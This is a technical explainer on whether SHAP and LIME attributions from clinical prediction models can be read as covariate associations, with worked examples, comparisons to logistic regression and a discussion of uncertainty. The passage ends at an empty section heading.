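# SHAP and LIME as estimators of covariate associations, and the uncertainty of their results

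## What does it mean to read an explanation as a covariate association?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining the predictions of a trained machine-learning model. Given a model and one case, such as a patient, each method assigns every input variable a number, called its attribution, that describes how much the variable raised or lowered the model's prediction for that case. Many researchers also read the attributions as findings about which variables are associated with the outcome in the real world. This reading is sometimes valid, but only under conditions that neither method checks.

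Zhang's *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk* (2026) is a typical case. Zhang trained six models on the records of 3,018 adult patients at one academic medical centre, combined with census data about their neighbourhoods, to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The best was XGBoost, which sums many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who returned above a random patient who did not, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.82). Zhang then drew the SHAP values as a beeswarm plot, with one row per variable and one dot per patient in each row, and concluded that prior admissions and comorbidity had "strong positive associations with readmission risk". This conclusion is about patients, but the plot describes the model's predictions. Zhang also gives no confidence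 intervals for the SHAP results.

In *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19*, Jensen, Zargari Marandi and colleagues (2026) explicitly use the words "risk factors". They trained two machine-learning models on data from 2,625 hospitalised patients, took the ten variables with the largest SHAP values from each, and compared them with the nine statistically significant variables of an earlier Cox model (a regression model for the time until an event, here death). Five variables appeared on all three lists, three only on both machine-learning lists, and four only in the Cox model. The comparison is odd because a top-ten list always has ten entries, even if none of the variables predicts the outcome, while a list of significant variables can be empty.

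### The two stages

Both studies fit a flexible classifier and then explain it. Such a model, for example boosted trees, a random forest or a neural network, does not fix in advance the form of the relation between inputs and outcome. The covariates are the inputs whose relation to the outcome is of interest. The mechanism that produces the covariates and the outcome, called the data-generating process, is unknown outside a simulation. The classifier is meant to approximate the regression function, $p(x)=P(Y=1\mid X=x)$, which is the true probability of the outcome $Y$ among people with covariate values $x$.

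*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) uses real data on Portuguese schoolchildren to show why it can be difficult to read the relation between a covariate and an outcome off a model. A linear model gives 0.77 extra points in mathematics for each extra point in Portuguese, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.91, and a researcher can report that number directly. A neural network with all the available covariates cuts the squared prediction error from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of that gain presumably comes from the extra covariates, since the linear model had only one. But no single weight in the network corresponds to anything about pupils. A post hoc explanation, a summary of the fitted model that a separate method computes after training, is meant to take the coefficient's place.

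### Odds ratios, intervals and coverage

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the usual measure of association is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, $p/(1-p)$. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Construction and internal validation of a machine learning model*, give the counts for heart failure and 30-day readmission among 720 patients after hip surgery:

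| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Odds of readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 7 | 42 | 7/42 = 0.167 |
| No heart failure | 24 | 647 | 24/647 = 0.037 |

The odds ratio is 0.167/0.037, or about 4.5. Statisticians usually work with its natural logarithm, here 1.50, because on that scale zero means no association and doubling the odds is as far from zero as halving them.

These 720 patients are a sample, and another 720 would give another number. The quantity that the sample is supposed to reveal, the odds ratio in the whole population of such patients, is the estimand. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. For a log odds ratio from a table like this one it is approximately the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts:

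$$\sqrt{1/7+1/42+1/24+1/647}\approx 0.46.$$

The 95% confidence interval for the log odds ratio is 1.50 ± 1.96 standard errors, which converts to an odds ratio of roughly 1.8 to 11.0. The interval is wide mainly because one cell of the table holds only seven patients.

The "95%" means that if someone drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals should contain the true odds ratio. The share that actually contain it is called the interval's coverage. Even a narrow interval is bad if it is labeled 95% but has 70% coverage.

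### Unconditional and conditional association

The odds ratio of 4.5 compares patients with and without heart failure, without adjusting for any other covariates. It measures an unconditional association, meaning that knowing only whether a patient has heart failure helps predict readmission. A conditional association remains when the other covariates are held fixed. Here, that would mean heart failure still helps predict readmission among patients with the same age, albumin and other covariates.

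A covariate can have a conditional association with the outcome without an unconditional one, and the reverse is also possible. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. In the first, the outcome is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it, so each coin has only a conditional association with it. In the second, the outcome equals one covariate exactly, and another covariate is a noisy copy of the first. The copy predicts the outcome quite well on its own but adds nothing once the original is known, so it has only an unconditional association.

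Noisy copies are common in medical data. In the COVID-19 trial, an early Cox analysis found that a composite score of vital signs, the National Early Warning Score, was significantly associated with death before adjustment for other covariates but not after. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the score overlaps with the patient's respiratory status, which was already in the model. A doctor with no other information should consider the score a risk factor, but it may be of little use to one who already knows the respiratory status. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at a time, so a researcher has to choose the type before choosing the method.

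### What a regression table contains and a SHAP plot lacks

Logistic regression settles the choice by its form. It assumes that the log odds of the outcome are a weighted sum of the covariates,

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d,$$

so that $\beta_j$ is the change in log odds for one more unit of covariate $j$ with the others held fixed, and $e^{\beta_j}$ is a conditional odds ratio.

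*Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model*, a study of blood clots after surgery for brain injury, contains a typical table of results. From one row, a reader can get the direction of an association, its size in known units, a range for that size and a test of whether it differs from zero. General anaesthesia, compared with regional, has a coefficient of 0.297, which is an odds ratio of 1.35, with a 95% interval of 0.96 to 1.88. That interval contains 1, so the data are compatible with no association. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.17, which puts the coefficient about 1.7 standard errors from zero and gives a p-value near 0.08.

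*Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons* reports SHAP results for patients with type 2 diabetes. The most important "risk factor" for 30-day readmission is age, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.0112, followed by length of stay with 0.0106. (The mean absolute SHAP value is the average size of a covariate's attributions over a sample, ignoring their signs.) Another sample of patients might well reverse this order, and the two values alone are not enough to judge how likely that is.

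| | Logistic regression table | Ordinary SHAP plot | Ordinary LIME plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the number | Log odds of the outcome, other covariates fixed | The model's predictions, case by case | The model's predictions near one case |
| Direction | Sign of the coefficient | Colour pattern of a beeswarm; absent from a bar chart of mean absolute values | Sign of the weight |
| Confidence interval | Yes | No | No |
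| Test of no association | Yes | No | No |

LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's predictions at artificial points around one case. It does not use patients' outcomes at this stage, so its coefficients are less like those of an ordinary regression than they appear.

The interval in a regression table has its stated coverage only if the log odds have the assumed form, and a badly wrong logistic regression can produce a narrow interval around a misleading estimate. Researchers use flexible classifiers partly to avoid that assumption, which is a good reason, but they lose the interval and the test.

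### Three conditions, and a separate question of uncertainty

Write $\hat f$ for the fitted model, $p$ for the regression function and $\theta$ for the estimand, the association that the researcher wants. Let $E(\hat f)$ be what the explanation method computes, and let $S$ be the property that a reader takes it to show, for instance how much a prediction rises with age. Reading the explanation as an association then relies on a chain:

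$$E(\hat f)\approx S(\hat f)\approx S(p)=\theta.$$

Each link is a condition, and each can fail while the other two hold.

**The explanation must describe the model correctly.** Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, show a heart-disease model for which the SHAP values for age rise with age among one patient and the 50 most similar patients. Yet when they change only that patient's age in the model, the predicted risk falls. The SHAP values of the other covariates can shift with age too, and a plot for age alone leaves those shifts out. So the natural reading of the plot is wrong about the model, before any question about real patients comes up. (They call it a common misinterpretation to assume that the usual version of SHAP gives insight into real-world statistical or causal relationships.)

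**The model must match the regression function.** A good AUC is limited evidence of this because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Squaring every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged but alter every odds ratio that the model implies. The training objective also matters. Freiesleben and colleagues explain that the ideal model under a logarithmic loss is the regression function itself, whereas under a loss that only counts misclassified cases, the ideal model predicts just the more likely class and gives no odds to compare. They also require $S$ to be continuous, because otherwise a model very close to $p$ could still give an answer far from $S(p)$.

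**The quantity computed must be the association wanted.** A method can fail this condition even when the model is perfect. Getting an unconditional association from the regression function requires averaging over the other covariates as they are distributed among people with a given value of the covariate in question. A conditional association requires holding them fixed. A method that does neither, or mixes the two, correctly computes a different quantity. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package for importance scores, makes the related point that scores measuring a loss in predictive accuracy quantify reliance on a covariate under one particular way of removing it, not statistical dependence in general.

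The hip-surgery study shows how hard it is to tell from a SHAP plot why it differs from the raw data. In Dou and colleagues' plot, shorter warming of the patient during surgery is associated with a higher predicted risk of readmission. In the raw data, the readmitted patients had been warmed slightly longer, 23.8 minutes on average against 22.3, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). The plot may misdescribe the model, or the model may have fitted noise, which would not be surprising with 31 readmissions in all and about 22 in the training set. Or short warming may really go with readmission among patients who are alike in the model's other four covariates, which are albumin, age, temperature and heart failure. The plot looks the same in all three cases. Dou and colleagues do warn that their rankings may be unstable. A covariate's absence from the plot is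 no more informative. Hypothermia during surgery affected 64.5% of readmitted patients and 37.4% of the others, but a selection algorithm had discarded it before they fitted the final model.

All three conditions concern what the number estimates, which is a separate matter from how precisely it does so. Freiesleben and colleagues divide the error into model error and estimation error. Model error is the difference between the fitted model's answer and the ideal model's. Estimation error comes from computing the summary on a finite set of cases. Using more cases at the explanation stage reduces the estimation error but not the model error. An interval that reflects only estimation error can therefore be very narrow and still miss the association in the population.

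### Association and cause

Even if every condition holds and the interval is valid, the result is an association. It does not show how the outcome would change if someone changed the covariate, which is the causal effect. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated hospital patients with known causes of kidney disease, trained XGBoost on 20,000 of them, and got a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.80. In the SHAP plot, older age was associated with lower risk, although age raises the risk in the simulation. The sample contained only people in hospital, and both age and kidney disease make hospital admission more likely, so a young inpatient was more likely than an old one to have kidney disease. Insulin prescription was the top covariate because it stood in for diabetes, which the model did not include. It had no causal effect, so taking patients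 off insulin would not have changed their risk of kidney disease. Both patterns accurately described the data.

SHAP's documentation includes *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, in which Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against reading explanations causally. Applied papers often repeat the warning, sometimes after using causal language themselves. *Externally Validated Machine Learning Models for 30-/90-/180-Day Unplanned Readmission*, a study of head and neck cancer, describes its leading predictors as "key drivers of readmission" and then states that the SHAP values must not be read causally. The month of discharge was one of the three most influential variables at 30 days.

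Logistic regression coefficients can also be misread as causal effects. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient in a regression table this way, when the assumptions needed for that typically hold for at most one covariate. Carriero and colleagues stress that their conclusion applies equally to models that are transparent by design.

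## How do SHAP and LIME compute their numbers?

SHAP is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the rule to the predictions of machine-learning models and named the result SHAP, though a few earlier papers had used the same idea. Both SHAP and LIME run the fitted model on artificial inputs and compare its outputs.

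### The Shapley value

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce the rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Let $v(S)$ be the profit when the group $S$ comes. An employee's contribution is the extra profit when she joins, but this depends on who is already there. The Shapley value therefore averages her contribution over every order in which the $d$ employees could arrive:

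$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $D$ is the set of all employees, and the fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of the following properties, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, restate:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payoff, $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$.
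- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two others, so are its shares, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its shares by that constant.

Lundberg and Lee show that a different set of three properties also leads to the Shapley value. One of them, consistency, means that a covariate's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the covariate adds at least as much to every group as before.

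These proofs, which show that there is only one fair way to divide the payoffs, are the usual reason for preferring SHAP to other attribution methods. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that they take the function $v$ as given. This function sets the payoffs, and there are several ways to define it.

### What it means for a covariate to be absent

In SHAP, the players are the covariates, and the payoff is the model's output for one patient. So $v(S)$ should be the output when only the covariates in $S$ are known. Most classifiers, however, need a value for every input, so the albumin column must still be filled in when albumin is not in $S$.

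The simplest solution is a single reference patient, called a baseline. Herren and Hahn (2022) describe this method in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*. The covariates in $S$ keep the values of the patient being explained, and the others take the baseline's values. With three covariates, this gives eight synthetic patients, one for each possible $S$. The result can depend heavily on the baseline. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 under one coding of gender and −10 under the other, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

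SHAP therefore usually averages over many baselines. There are two main ways to choose them. **Marginal SHAP** draws the absent covariates from their overall distribution:

$$v(S)=E\bigl[\hat f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $x_S$ are the patient's own values and $X_{\bar S}$ are the random values of the absent covariates. **Conditional SHAP** draws them only from patients who match on the covariates that are present:

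$$v(S)=E\bigl[\hat f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

If the covariates are independent, the two are the same.

### A worked example with an interaction

Suppose two independent binary covariates are each present in half of all patients, and the model's log odds are

$$\hat f(x)=-2+x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2.$$

The log odds are −2 for a patient with neither covariate, −1 for a patient with one, and 2 for a patient with both. To explain the prediction for a patient with both, SHAP needs four values of $v$:

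| Known covariates | Calculation | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mean of −2, −1, −1 and 2 | −0.5 |
| $x_1=1$ | Mean of −1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| $x_2=1$ | Mean of −1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| Both | The prediction itself | 2 |

If $x_1$ is added first, it raises the value from −0.5 to 0.5, a gain of 1. If it is added second, it raises the value from 0.5 to 2, a gain of 1.5. The average gain is 1.25. The same calculation gives 1.25 for $x_2$, and the two sum to 2.5, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

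A reader used to regression tables might take 1.25 for a log odds ratio, which would make the odds ratio 3.5. But this model has no such odds ratio. Having $x_1$ raises the log odds by 1 among patients without $x_2$ and by 3 among patients with it, so the odds ratios are 2.7 and 20.1. The attribution differs from both because SHAP compares the patient with an average over everyone, including those who also have $x_1$. To see where 1.25 comes from, rewrite the model around its average:

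$$\hat f(x)=-0.5+2(x_1-\tfrac12)+2(x_2-\tfrac12)+2(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12).$$

For the patient with both covariates, the last three terms are 1, 1 and 0.5. Each covariate gets its own term and half of the shared one. Herren and Hahn show that SHAP values in general are calculated by dividing terms like these among the covariates. Statisticians call the full set of terms a functional ANOVA decomposition.

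A single attribution doesn't separate the covariate's own part from its share of the interaction. For tree models, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced SHAP interaction values, which report the two separately. Here the covariate's own part would be 1 and its share of the interaction 0.25.

### Marginal against conditional SHAP

Now suppose the model uses only one covariate, $\hat f(x)=x_1$. A second binary covariate $x_2$ agrees with $x_1$ in 90% of patients, and each is present in half of them. For a patient with both:

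| | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$ with $x_1=1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with $x_2=1$ known | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $v$ with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Attribution of $x_2$ | 0 | 0.2 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. Marginal SHAP fills in $x_1$ from all patients, so knowing $x_2$ changes nothing. Conditional SHAP fills it in from patients who have $x_2$, 90% of whom also have $x_1$. Its attribution of $x_2$ is therefore the average of 0.9 − 0.5 and 1 − 1, which is 0.2, even though the model does not use $x_2$.

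*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which the two covariates are always equal. Conditional SHAP then assigns 0.25 to each, so they look equally important even though the model uses only $x_1$. This is consistent with the dummy-player property, which applies to the game $v$, not the model $\hat f$. In the game, $x_2$ contributes because it carries information about $x_1$.

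Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the marginal one as an approximation, assuming that covariates are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right definition. They treat the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. To find the effect of setting one input to 1, one sets it and lets the other inputs vary as they normally do, which gives the marginal expectation. The argument is only about the computer program, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what among real patients. In their view, researchers who devised better estimates of the conditional expectation were therefore making SHAP worse.

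The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it feeds the model combinations of covariate values that rarely or never occur, such as one patient's height and weight with another's body mass index. A flexible classifier has little or no training data for these combinations, so its predictions may be close to arbitrary.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model did, so the explanation should be true to the model, which favours marginal SHAP. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about any particular model, so the explanation should be true to the data, which favours conditional SHAP. The paper includes an experiment for each case.

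For the loans, they fitted a logistic regression to data from a lending site, replaced each applicant's covariates with their averages in the order that SHAP ranked them, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking, but this had to happen. For a model that is linear on the log-odds scale, the marginal SHAP value of a covariate is $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how far the log odds fall when the average replaces the applicant's value. The experiment is therefore a good illustration of what marginal SHAP computes but a weak test.

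The gene experiment is more informative. It used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a drug response simulated as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The fitted model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one covariate from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, but much of this advantage came from using the lasso. With an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated covariates, the model already divided credit among correlated genes, so marginal SHAP needed less correction.

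Conditional SHAP would be an odd choice for researchers who want to learn about associations, because the attribution it gives a covariate depends on which other covariates are included in the explanation. Chen and colleagues also fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey data from 25,535 people, without using body mass index. When they included body mass index in the conditional explanation, it received a nonzero attribution and the other covariates' attributions shrank, although the model was unchanged.

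### How the software computes the values

The Shapley formula involves every subset of the covariates. Ten covariates have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, and the calculation must be repeated for each patient. Software therefore either samples from the subsets or uses the model's structure to shorten the calculation.

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. Each subset $S$ becomes a row of ones and zeros that records which covariates are present, and $v(S)$ is the response. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression on all these rows gives the Shapley values exactly if the weights are

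$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

and the line passes through $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(D)$. With four covariates, subsets of one or three get a weight of 0.25 and subsets of two get 0.125. In practice, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of subsets.

Permutation sampling draws a random arrival order, adds the covariates one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. The Python package, also called SHAP, then repeats this with the order reversed. In the example with the interaction, $x_1$ gains 1 in the forward pass and 1.5 in the backward pass, and the average, 1.25, is the exact answer. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one forward and one backward pass give the exact answer for any model whose interactions involve at most two covariates. More complicated models need more orders, and their results contain some sampling noise. The R function *permshap*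 reports standard errors for this noise, but the Python package doesn't.

TreeSHAP is a fast algorithm for tree models, including random forests and XGBoost. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time for basic explanations of their kidney-disease data, which had 10,745 visits and 333 covariates. TreeSHAP doesn't sample subsets, so it has no noise from that source. It is often called exact, which means only that it computes the Shapley sum without error for a given $v$.

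One version of TreeSHAP computes marginal SHAP from a background sample. The other, path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no background sample. When it reaches a split on an absent covariate, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went down each. This was meant to approximate conditional SHAP. However, *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) notes that the weights implicitly assume that the covariates used for splitting are independent of the rest, and *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) reports high bias in simulations.

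*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that path-dependent values can also differ between two trees that make identical predictions. For the example $\hat f(x)=x_1$, one possible tree has a single split, on $x_1$. Since $x_2$ is not in the tree, the attributions are 0.5 and 0, the same as marginal SHAP. Another tree splits on $x_2$ first and then on $x_1$ in both branches. If only $x_2=1$ is known, the algorithm follows the $x_2=1$ branch, where 90% of the training cases have $x_1=1$, and gets 0.9. The attributions are then 0.3 and 0.2, the same as conditional SHAP. So in a forest of hundreds of trees, path-dependent values may mix marginal and conditional SHAP in proportions that depend on how the trees happened to grow.

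### Defaults, background samples and scales

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, write that the marginal version has become dominant in recent work. Defaults for tree models vary more. According to SHAP's documentation, its tree explainer computes marginal SHAP if the user supplies background data and path-dependent values otherwise. In shapiq, another Python package, the tree explainer defaults to path-dependent values, while the general explainer for tabular data defaults to marginal ones. Neither package estimates the full conditional distribution by default. If a paper states only that it applied SHAP to XGBoost, readers can't tell which quantity it reports.

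SHAP compares each case with the average patient in the background sample. In the example $\hat f(x)=x_1$, the marginal attribution of $x_1$ is 1 minus the share of background patients who have it. If that share is 40% instead of 50%, the attribution is 0.6 instead of 0.5. SHAP's standard background-data tool keeps at most 100 rows unless the user asks for more, and in a random sample of that size a true share of 50% could easily appear as 45% or 55%. SHAP's *Release notes* (May 2026) for version 0.52.0 mention a new log message that tells users when the tool has dropped rows. A researcher can also choose the background, for instance to compare patients only with others of the same sex, but this changes what the attributions measure.

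SHAP's attributions also depend on the scale of the model's output. For a binary outcome, SHAP explains XGBoost's log odds by default, but it explains probabilities for a random forest from the scikit-learn library, so the sizes of the two models' attributions are not comparable. No formula converts one patient's attributions from one scale to the other, because averaging probabilities and averaging log odds give different results. In the example with the interaction, the patient with both covariates has a predicted probability of 0.88 against an average of 0.38, and each covariate gets 0.25. Applying the logistic function to the log-odds attribution of 1.25 would give 0.78, which has no useful meaning. Whether two covariates interact also depends on the scale, because a model that is additive in log odds is not additive in probabilities.

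### LIME step by step

LIME approximates the model near one case by a simpler model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, developed it mainly with text and images. For a document, the procedure is:

1. Perturb: create thousands of altered copies by deleting random words.
2. Predict: run the classifier on each copy and record the predicted probability.
3. Weight: give copies that are closer to the original more weight.
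4. Fit: choose a small number $K$ of words and fit a weighted linear regression of the predictions on their presence or absence.

If $z_i$ is an altered copy and $z_i'$ is its row of ones and zeros, where 1 means that the copy keeps that part of the original, the regression minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(\hat f(z_i)-w_0-w^\top z_i'\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

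with at most $K$ non-zero weights in $w$. $D$ is a measure of distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finding the best $K$ covariates exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with a lasso and then estimate their weights by least squares. Those weights are the LIME coefficients.

In a table of patients, there are no words to delete, so the software has to replace some of the patient's values with others, and it needs a rule for drawing them. Take the example with the interaction again, with artificial points spread evenly over the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $D^2$ be the number of covariates that differ from the patient's, and set $\sigma=1$. For the patient with both covariates, points that keep $x_2$ then carry 73% of the weight and points that change it carry 27%. The LIME coefficient of $x_1$ on the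 log-odds scale is

$$0.73\times 3+0.27\times 1\approx 2.46.$$

LIME's coefficient for $x_1$ is 0.49 on the probability scale, which Ribeiro and colleagues use. The log-odds coefficient is about twice the SHAP value of 1.25 because LIME compares having $x_1$ with not having it, whereas SHAP compares this patient with the average. The log-odds coefficient also depends on LIME's settings. A narrower kernel would bring it closer to 3 and a wider one closer to 2.

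KernelSHAP fits the same regression as LIME, but replaces the kernel above with the Shapley weights and drops the limit of $K$ covariates. LIME gives little weight to points that differ from the patient in almost every covariate, while KernelSHAP gives them the same weight as points that differ in only one.

### From single cases to the whole sample

The calculations described so far explain one prediction, but a claim about a risk factor concerns a population. To make such a claim, researchers usually compute attributions for every patient and then plot or average them.

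In the example with the interaction, the four kinds of patient are equally common:

| Patient | SHAP value of $x_1$ | LIME coefficient for keeping the patient's own $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1,\ x_2=1$ | 1.25 | 2.46 |
| $x_1=1,\ x_2=0$ | 0.75 | 1.54 |
| $x_1=0,\ x_2=1$ | −1.25 | −2.46 |
| $x_1=0,\ x_2=0$ | −0.75 | −1.54 |

A beeswarm plot would show these SHAP values as four clusters of dots in the row for $x_1$. Patients with $x_1$ would be on the right in one colour and those without it on the left in another, and readers would correctly conclude that the model predicts higher risk for patients with $x_1$. The two clusters on each side are a sign of an interaction, but the row doesn't show that the interaction is with $x_2$.

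The signed SHAP values average to zero, so a bar chart of their averages would be useless. The usual summary is the mean absolute SHAP value, $E|\phi_j(X)|$, which is 1.0 here. Whitehouse and colleagues name the mean squared value, $E[\phi_j(X)^2]$, as the other common choice. The mean absolute value depends on both the strength of the relation and how common the covariate is. For a binary covariate with coefficient $\beta$ and no interactions, the mean absolute marginal SHAP value is $2|\beta|q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of patients who have the covariate. A coefficient of 1 gives 0.5 if half the patients have it and 0.18 if a tenth do, although the odds ratio is the same.

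LIME coefficients also cancel when averaged if they follow the original coding. For a patient without $x_1$, keeping the patient's own value means keeping $x_1=0$, so the coefficient is negative, and the average over all four kinds of patient is zero. If the regression uses $x_1$ itself as the input, all four coefficients are positive and average 2.0. In this balanced example, that is also the average of the model's two log odds ratios, 1 and 3. Two researchers could therefore average LIME coefficients for the same model, and one could report 0 while the other reports 2.0. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues instead computed a global importance score as the square root of the summed absolute coefficients, $\sqrt{\sum_i|w_{ij}|}$, and used it to pick a few varied cases to show to a user.

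## Do the explanations describe the fitted model correctly?

A patient's SHAP values always add up to the difference between her prediction and the average prediction, so they cannot misdescribe the model if they are read only as a division of that difference. But most readers want to know how the model responds to a covariate, such as whether this patient's predicted risk would rise if she were older, or change at all if her albumin were different. Even perfectly computed SHAP values may not answer these questions.

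### Can a SHAP value show how the model responds?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a flexible enough class of models, SHAP values come with no guarantee of answering such questions better than random guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions for a case add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. This is the efficiency property under another name.
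- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one covariate each, $\hat f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then covariate $j$ gets the attribution that the method would give it for $f_j$ alone.

Marginal SHAP has both. Now suppose a reader has to decide whether the predicted risk of a 60-year-old patient rises or falls with age between 55 and 65, with everything else about the patient fixed. The reader can use any rule, but only the SHAP values. Let the specificity be the probability that the rule correctly accepts a rising model, and the sensitivity the probability that it correctly detects a falling one, each in the worst case over all models with the behaviour in question. The theorem states that

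$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip already achieves this, with 50% for both.

The proof assumes that some background patients have ages outside the range in question, and that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in either way near the patient and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Boosted trees don't strictly satisfy it because they are piecewise constant, but the proof's construction also works with steps instead of slopes.

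Two models that use only age illustrate the proof. Both predict log odds of −1 at age 60, but between 55 and 65 one model's predictions rise with age and the other's fall. One can choose their predictions for people under 55 or over 65 so that the average prediction is −2 in both models. By completeness, age then gets an attribution of −1 − (−2) = 1 in both, so no rule that uses only the attribution can distinguish the models. Linearity extends the argument to models with more covariates.

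This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP is misleading for a typical model. It does not apply to readers who know that the model is linear, because they can divide the SHAP value by the patient's distance from the mean to get the coefficient. The theorem also does not cover LIME, which is not complete, or conditional SHAP, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result but have not proved one. They have one average-case result, for one-covariate models of the form $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable background, the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

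They also ran an experiment with neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of them tabular. For each test case, they varied one covariate by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the model's output was higher on average after an increase or after a decrease. They then tried to predict this direction from the attribution. SHAP was close to random guessing on almost all the datasets, while LIME and the plain gradient (the model's slope at the case itself) did much better on some of the tabular ones.

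However, the experiment is less damaging to SHAP than it looks, because it took a large positive attribution to mean that raising the covariate raises the output. This fails even for a linear model with a positive coefficient, where a patient whose value is below the mean gets a negative SHAP value although raising the covariate would still raise the prediction. Results for Integrated Gradients, a related method that compares each case with a single baseline, support this explanation. It generally did better when the baseline was each covariate's minimum, which no patient is below, than when it was the mean. The experiment is therefore good evidence against reading a direction from the sign of a SHAP value, but weaker evidence against beeswarm plots, where the colours show whether each patient's own value is high or low.

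Readers can misread a SHAP value of zero in the same way. Even in a linear model, a patient who is exactly average on a covariate gets a SHAP value of zero for that covariate, however large its coefficient. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

A more direct method is to change the input and run the model again, as in the earlier heart-disease example. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when there is a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. If the aim is to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ of the patient, $n$ random checks succeed with probability

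$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, five checks have a 92% chance of detecting a 1% change in output within a 5% change in one covariate. Checking ten covariates jointly takes about 20,000 runs, which is still feasible for most models.

### When is an explanation informative?

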